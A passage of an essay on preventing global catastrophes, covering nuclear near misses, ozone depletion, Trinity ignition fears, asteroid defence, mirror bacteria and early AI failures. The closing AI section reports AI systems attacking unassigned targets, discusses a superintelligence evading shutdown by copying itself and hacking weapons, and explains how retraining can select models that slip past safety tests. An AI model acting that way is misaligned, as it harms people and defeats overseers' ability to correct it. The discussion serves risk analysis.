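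Counting incidents does not settle the matter. If there had been 20 serious near misses and none led to war, the method used above would give an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the chance that any one of them would lead to war. With 100 near misses, the bound would fall to 3 per cent. A longer list therefore makes each incident look less dangerous, but it also means that incidents happen more often. Nobody knows the true number, because governments keep them secret.

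It is more useful to ask what would have happened without whatever stopped a particular incident. In September 1983, several command centres, the Soviet leadership and a deliberate delay still stood between the alarm and a launch. Aboard B-59, only the men around Savitsky could keep his order from causing a nuclear explosion among American warships. The first case is decent evidence that safeguards work, and the second, if Ketov's account is right, is evidence that they nearly failed. Nuclear weapons have been managed well in some respects and badly in others, and avoiding catastrophe has also taken luck.

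### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

Most researchers who have studied the question think a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, although it could kill most people alive. Russia Matters quotes an estimate that a war in 1983 would have killed a hundred million people on the first day and perhaps a billion within months. Famine might kill many more, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere, and the death toll depends heavily on that.

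Even under the worst of these estimates, billions of people would survive, some of them in countries such as New Zealand that grow plenty of food and are far from likely targets. Ord estimated about a one in a thousand chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a large nuclear war would very likely become a global catastrophe, but resilience, the last layer of defence, would probably prevent extinction.

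The survivors would then face a recovery that Herman Kahn planned for but nobody has attempted. After a war between the largest nuclear powers, the countries best able to send food and other aid would need it themselves.

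## The ozone layer: action before most of the harm

The first warning about the ozone layer came from a calculation, whereas governments trying to prevent nuclear war had already seen what the first bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy the ozone that shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs. Thirteen years later, governments signed a treaty to cut CFC production, before the gases had done most of the damage they could do.

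### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs began as a safety improvement. Chemists working for General Motors developed them in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs are not toxic, do not burn and react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades while air currents carry them up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which start a cycle:

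Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom (Cl) pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃). The resulting compound then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

The losses are worst over Antarctica because a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, according to NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Chemical reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into destructive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, these destroy much of the ozone within weeks, which Molina and Rowland had not foreseen.

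### From a prediction to a treaty

Chemical companies disputed the theory, but many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1975 Oregon became the first state to pass a ban. The United States prohibited CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps around the same time. These governments acted on theory alone, and the bans cost fairly little because pump sprays and other propellants did the same job. World production of the main CFCs fell for several years, then rose again in the 1980s as manufacturers used more of them in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning.

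Meanwhile, the predicted harm shrank. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 per cent. In March 1985 countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (WMO, 2025). But the convention committed them mainly to research and sharing information, and did not require any cuts.

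Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. At the time, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole announced that ozone was vanishing where reactive chlorine was high, which showed that chlorine was the cause.

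In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives. That month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. In 1990 governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 for industrial countries, and in 1992 they brought that deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

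### How far this was prevention

The 1970s bans on CFCs in spray cans were prevention in the strict sense, because governments imposed them before anyone had detected harm. But only a few countries adopted them, and they did not cover most other uses of CFCs.

It is harder to say whether the 1987 treaty was based on theory alone. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. On his account, they acted on the same theory as before, with better models. But the delegates and the voters at home had all heard about the hole, and that probably made some difference.

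The complete phase-out was essential, but it came after damage had been measured. Later calculations showed that chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising even if every country had obeyed the original 1987 treaty. Most of the success therefore came from responding to damage rather than preventing it. The early theory was still valuable. Because of it, scientists knew where to look when the hole appeared, and diplomats had a draft treaty to strengthen. Without Molina and Rowland's work, researchers in 1985 would have had much less idea of what was causing the hole.

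Anticipation can evidently work with somewhat less knowledge than Wildavsky and Wildavsky thought it required. The negotiators in Montreal knew the remedy, which was to stop releasing the gases, but official estimates of the harm had varied by a factor of at least four in the previous eight years.

The response did not prevent all the harm. CFCs already released kept drifting upwards, so ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere did not peak until around 2000, about 15 years after Farman's team reported the hole. The extra ultraviolet light has also caused some cases of skin cancer.

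### The world avoided

In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had ever regulated these chemicals. Their model linked atmospheric chemistry to winds and temperatures, so ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and the cooling could in turn affect the ozone. They assumed that production would grow by 3 per cent a year, well below the growth rate before 1974, which would make annual production in 2065 about 12 times that of 1980.

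In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. In a city such as Washington, fair-skinned people would have burned in about five minutes.

By contrast, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed roughly constant until about 2053. It then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Anyone measuring ozone only there would have had about 80 years of reassuring results after Molina and Rowland's warning.

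The simulation shows how large the danger was, but it overstates what the Montreal Protocol achieved because it assumes that governments would have done nothing for 90 years, even once people were getting sunburnt within minutes. They would more likely have signed a treaty later, after much more damage. In a 2015 study, the atmospheric chemist Martyn Chipperfield and his colleagues avoided some of this problem by looking at a shorter period. They found that without the Protocol the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013.

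Even the ozone loss in Newman's simulation of 2065 would probably not have killed everyone. People could have covered up and stayed indoors at midday, although the damage to crops and marine life might have been severe. The ozone layer is a good test of whether countries can cooperate against a worldwide danger, but if the first treaty had failed, people could still have negotiated another.

### When the ozone layer will recover

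In November 2026 NOAA and NASA said that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish an assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

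The hole's size in any one year is weak evidence of this trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone loss of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak season. An unusually strong polar vortex was the main cause. Newman estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

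A loophole in the treaty could slow the recovery. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, because experts in the 1990s expected this use to decline and only 0.5 per cent of production to leak. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent typically escapes. It projected that chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2066 with leaks at 0.5 per cent, but in 2073 at current rates, a delay of seven years, with a likely range of 6 to 11.

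Part of the growth in feedstock use comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Western compares this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels. Diplomats have improved the Montreal Protocol by trial and error, much as engineers improved the airliner. Hydrofluorocarbons, an earlier group of replacements, do not harm ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed to reduce them too in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026*, that amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

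### What made success possible

The damage was slow, so scientists had 11 years between the first prediction and the discovery of the hole to measure reactions, build models and argue with industry. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that this was largely luck. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and he argued that if companies had developed similar compounds based on bromine, there would probably have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. An extinction-level danger might develop in months or days, or cause no measurable harm until it was too late to stop, as with tropical ozone in Newman's simulation.

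People could also measure emissions of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, even when producers hid them. In 2018 NOAA scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Monitoring still has gaps in much of the world. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments discussed new stations but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

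Only a few companies made CFCs, so regulators knew whom to regulate. Most of the companies were in the United States, western Europe and Japan, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. A treaty among the main manufacturers would not be enough to control a danger that small groups could create with ordinary equipment.

Substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of regulation. DuPont largely gave up looking for them around 1980, when new controls seemed unlikely and the alternatives cost more than CFCs. It resumed in 1986, as negotiations approached, and told the American government that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Poorer countries got extra time and money to switch. At the Kigali meeting, governments agreed on $695 million for this work in 2027 to 2029, a little over half of it in new contributions. Refrigerator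 owners did not care which gas kept their food cold. A substitute is harder to find when the same property makes a technology both useful and dangerous, which may be true of general problem-solving ability in an advanced AI.

Finally, the ozone layer repairs itself. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules, so people only had to stop adding chlorine and wait. The wait is long because CFC-12, one of the most common ozone-depleting gases, lasts about a century on average. Even if nobody released any more, about two thirds of what is in the air today would still be there in 2066. But CFCs do not reproduce or adapt to efforts to remove them. An organism that spread by itself, or an AI that could copy itself to new computers, might keep doing damage long after people had stopped making it.

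## Atmospheric ignition, asteroids and mirror bacteria

Governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely only after scientists had measured the damage. People can also act before they are harmed, and scientists have done so a few times against dangers that looked as if they might kill everyone. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb calculated whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster, and since 2024 biologists have urged one another not to create mirror bacteria.

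### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out such a reaction, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

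Hans Bethe, who was also at Berkeley, did a rough calculation and found the reaction extremely unlikely. He said in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that this soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he returned from seeing Compton. Emil Konopinski later analyzed the problem in detail at Los Alamos. The best-known version of that analysis, which he wrote with Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it may differ from what the physicists had before the test.

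Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast burning air would lose energy with how fast it would gain it:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The reaction can sustain itself only if this factor is below 1. They deliberately exaggerated the energy gains by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful likely reaction. The main energy loss came from electrons, which pick up energy from hot nuclei and give off X-rays as they swerve past the nuclei. Air lets X-rays through, so their energy escapes without heating anything nearby.

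At lower temperatures the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, which the three men called "disquieting". But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. To sustain the reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across, which would have taken the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first bomb split about one kilogram. Real explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

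Even so, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not rule out a more complicated kind of burning. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, without telling the young scientists who used it the reason for the measurements. They found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take an explosion of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

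### Who let the Trinity test go ahead

The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In the popular version of the story, Compton had set a limit on the acceptable risk. That version comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

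Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible", so there was no probability to calculate. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball questions the interview itself, noting that many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The 1946 report gives safety factors but nothing like a three-in-a-million figure.

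The physicists seem to have settled the matter among themselves. Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the bomb project, gave the final go-ahead on the morning of the test, when their main worry was the weather. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, complained in an interview with The Real News Network that no scientist had come forward to warn of the danger to life on earth. Scientists who thought ignition impossible had little reason to give a warning, but Bethe said that Compton, one of the most senior scientists on the project, never saw the detailed calculations and went on worrying.

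Before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, a senior science administrator watching from a distance, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. The following year Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, heard about plans for an underwater nuclear test and wrote that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

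The physicists deserve credit for taking Teller's question seriously and for choosing assumptions that made ignition more likely. But they only had to check whether the danger was real. It wasn't, so they never had to give up the bomb, and nobody knows whether they would have done so in the middle of a war if they had calculated a safety factor of 0.9.

### Castle Bravo and the chance of a mistake

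The Berkeley group also mistakenly thought that summer that an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, the fuel they had in mind for a hydrogen bomb. Bethe told Horgan that this later proved very difficult. That mistake did no harm, but a later one at Los Alamos did.

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and got 15. Other accounts give a slightly lower prediction. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which, when hit by a neutron, produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute very little. But fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, producing a great deal of extra tritium. Fallout spread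 over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The Bravo designers had left out a reaction that mattered, rather than made a slip in arithmetic. The same kind of error could have undermined the ignition calculation, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate the reactions they knew about but not one they had missed.

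Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo as an example in a more general argument about very small risks. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The first part is the risk calculated in the report, weighted by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, weighted by the chance that it is. When the calculated risk is tiny, the second part can be far larger than the first. The first row of the table is the example given by Ord and his colleagues, and each of the other two changes one number.

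| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |

The last row shows that a lower calculated probability may make no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce a black hole that destroyed the earth. The chance of a mistake in any human argument for that figure is far higher than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

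A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and for most dangers any figure is little more than a guess.

Before the RHIC, an earlier accelerator in New York state, began running in 2000, physicists had argued that it was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying planets or stars. In 2005, when the machine had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this argument overlooked the selection effect, which makes the earth's own survival weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion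 per year, so the machine was safe after all.

The best remedy is to have several independent arguments. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If one didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got stuck in the earth. Even if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that such black holes could not consume the earth quickly. Ord and his colleagues thought the combination much stronger than any single argument, though they still wanted people from outside physics to examine the remaining risk.

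Taken too far, this kind of reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. Their correction also matters much less when the estimated risk is already large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about AI, where people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. A flaw in an argument for a 10 per cent risk could mean the true figure is higher or lower.

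### Finding asteroids before they hit

Predicting an asteroid's path is much easier than predicting what an untested bomb will do, because the physics is mostly gravity. The danger is also natural and rare. An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago and wiped out roughly three quarters of all species. An asteroid one kilometre wide would probably leave many survivors, but it could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

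In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the earth. The sight helped persuade American politicians to take impacts seriously. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It took slightly longer, but astronomers have now found about 95 per cent of an estimated 900, and none of those they have found is on course to hit the earth in the next century. They can estimate how many they have yet to find by checking how often their telescopes pick up asteroids already in the catalogue. If 95 out of every 100 large asteroids that a new survey detects are already known, the catalogue is probably about 95 per cent complete.

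Ord calculated in *The Precipice* that the chance of being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide is about 1 in 6,000 in an average century. If the known 95 per cent will miss, only the other 5 per cent still matter:

1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

Astronomers cut the estimated risk from asteroids by a factor of 20 without deflecting any. They found that this century is safer than most. If they had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, they would probably have had decades to prepare.

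Astronomers have found fewer than half of the smaller asteroids that could destroy a large city or region, those at least 140 metres wide. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of them by 2020. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide that nobody had detected exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, where flying glass and other effects of the blast injured about 1,500 people. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed up the search. Comets from the outer solar system are a harder problem, because one might appear only a year or less before impact.

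Forecasts improve quickly once astronomers spot an object. In February 2025 the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit the earth in 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent. Within days, new measurements of its orbit brought the figure close to zero.

NASA has also practised deflecting an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, into Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is around 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened the earth, but they made a convenient target because telescopes on the ground could time the orbit before and after the crash. The crash shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

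The impact blasted rock backwards off the surface, and the recoil made the push about 3.6 times what the spacecraft's own momentum would have given. The exact figure depends on how dense Dimorphos is. Engineers could not have learned the size of the push reliably from calculations alone, because it depends on what the surface is made of. The European Space Agency launched a second spacecraft, Hera, in 2024 to study the result up close.

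DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second, but this does not show that people could deflect an asteroid large enough to cause a global disaster. A similar asteroid a kilometre wide would have about 300 times the mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by less than a hundredth of a millimetre per second. Over ten years that would shift it by roughly 10 kilometres, while the earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide. Engineers would need many more spacecraft, much more warning or nuclear explosives, which nobody has tested for this purpose. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the earth could push one towards it.

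Still, if the attempt to deflect Dimorphos had failed, engineers would have lost only the spacecraft and could have tried again. People can practise deflecting asteroids by trial and error without exposing anyone to the danger of an impact.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules in the opposite form. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes such organisms as hypothetical, since nobody has made one.

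Biologists had good reasons for wanting to make mirror bacteria. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction, so they might make good drugs. Companies could grow mirror bacteria in tanks to mass-produce these proteins. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, two grants totalling nearly $4 million towards building mirror cells.

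Enthusiasm faded when synthetic biologists began to discuss the plan with scientists in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Part of the human immune response also depends on enzymes that cut up a microbe's proteins, and these enzymes cannot cut mirror proteins properly. An infection that the body barely noticed might therefore keep growing. Animals and plants could be vulnerable too, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would have trouble attacking mirror bacteria.

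The best reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would spread is that they might starve. Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria. But some nutrients have no handedness. The microbiologist Deepa Agashe used the example of photosynthetic bacteria, which need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that a lack of predators could make up for scarce food, and that someone could engineer mirror bacteria to digest ordinary nutrients.

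In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. Several of them had earlier hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They argued that nobody should do so unless new evidence showed that it was safe, and that funders should not pay for it. They wanted work on mirror molecules for drugs to continue. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist in the group, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape could be "devastating for the entire world". The group thought countermeasures were possible but probably not enough to prevent widespread harm, according to slides presented at the US National Academies.

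They expected that making a mirror bacterium, which was beyond the technology of 2024, would take at least another decade and a great deal of money. But the work is getting easier. In 2022 researchers in China made a mirror version of a large enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Someone who could build a cell from ordinary parts might later be able to build one from mirror parts. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

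Scientists have mostly restrained themselves so far. The signatories believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, The Biologist reports. They set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has organised meetings on the risks and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop. The workshop's proceedings came out as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Governments and international bodies have done more to study the danger than to legislate against it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States begin by working with other scientific powers, especially China. It argues that secrecy wouldn't work, because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that an agreement among American allies alone might start the race it was meant to prevent.

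Researchers also disagree about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Banning mirror ribosomes would deprive chemists of this tool, whereas banning only the finished bacterium would sacrifice very little today. A ribosome ban would also have to take effect well before anyone could make the bacterium.

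The case against mirror bacteria could be wrong, and Ord's formula applies to warnings as well as to reassurances. Nobody can run the decisive experiment without creating the danger, so the argument rests on tests of individual molecules and on general knowledge of immunity and ecology. But ignoring a correct warning could be much worse than heeding a mistaken one. Biologists might release an organism that nobody could recall, whereas drug makers would lose one possible way of producing mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in smaller quantities without bacteria.

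### How much people had to give up

These cases show that people can act on theory against a danger that has never killed anyone, which is evidence against the claim that humanity learns only from disaster. In each case, scientists could describe fairly exactly how the harm would happen, whether through nitrogen fusion, an asteroid collision or an infection the immune system failed to detect. Others could then check their reasoning. Experts have proposed several accounts of how an AI might come to kill everyone, but none is as precise.

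Precaution also required little sacrifice. Nobody profits from an asteroid impact, and DART cost about $325 million, less than many Hollywood studios spend on films in a year. No company depended on mirror bacteria, and no army is known to have wanted them. The scientists who stopped trying to create them gave up an ambitious project at least ten years from success, but most could continue closely related work.

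The atomic bomb is the only case in which people had a powerful reason to go ahead, because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test, but the project continued. Its scientists went on to build hydrogen bombs while the experiments Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted in 1942 were still under way at Oak Ridge.

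## AI failures so far and what was learned from them

Biologists could explain how mirror bacteria might get past an immune system before anyone had made any. AI developers can seldom predict in such detail how a new model will misbehave, so they mostly run it, see what goes wrong and correct it. In two incidents in July 2026, AI systems attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack. The incidents are early evidence of how well this trial-and-error method works.

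### The case for resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience to AI harms. They define resilience as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm", and would rather invest in it than restrict which models companies may release.

One of the main examples is the early internet worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while a fifteen-year-old could bring down a leading shopping website. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their code automatically and getting better at sending out fixes. These measures helped against attacks from any source. Governments did not respond by limiting access to computers.

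Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions on AI would hold. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To restrict dangerous abilities, a government would have to license new models and perhaps control what researchers publish. A breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat these controls, and Kapoor and Narayanan, like Wildavsky, distrust a defence that a single failure can undo everywhere.

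Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is mainly about misuse, meaning people who use AI to break into computers or make biological weapons. The essay does not discuss an AI that sets out to harm people on its own. Worms are a fair comparison for many kinds of misuse, because they left programmers alive and most of the economy running. For biological attacks, however, several of the proposals are really prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would stop an attacker before anyone fell ill. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires Congress and many federal agencies to work together on laws, funding and early warning, which those bodies have not done well.

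### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Other optimists argue that an AI could wipe out humanity only after people had missed several chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from books, articles and interviews. On this view, people would have to build a superintelligent AI, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off.

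The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity for as long as it needed people to supply its power and chips. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious users.

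Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. They argue that such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could earn its own money, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument depends heavily on the definition. An AI only about as capable as a human expert might well fail at some of these things, which would give people a real chance to stop it.

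Swoboda and colleagues find a more promising checkpoint in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. Models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause for six months, none of the leading ones did.

### Anthropic's "bumpers"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed using trial and error on early AI systems to achieve alignment, which means getting an AI to act as its developers intend. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter, assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough in the next few years to get it right by theory alone.

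Under this plan, developers train a model and then examine it in many ways. They might look for signs of bad intentions in its internal workings, tempt it to misbehave, or read its written reasoning. If they find a problem, they look for the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model only when it passes, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans.

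According to the essay, the method has a weakness because each round of testing and retraining favours models that can get past the tests. To illustrate when this matters with invented numbers, suppose the tests catch 95 per cent of misaligned models and never reject a good one, and the developers retrain until a model passes.

| Share of attempts that produce a misaligned model | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned |
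|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

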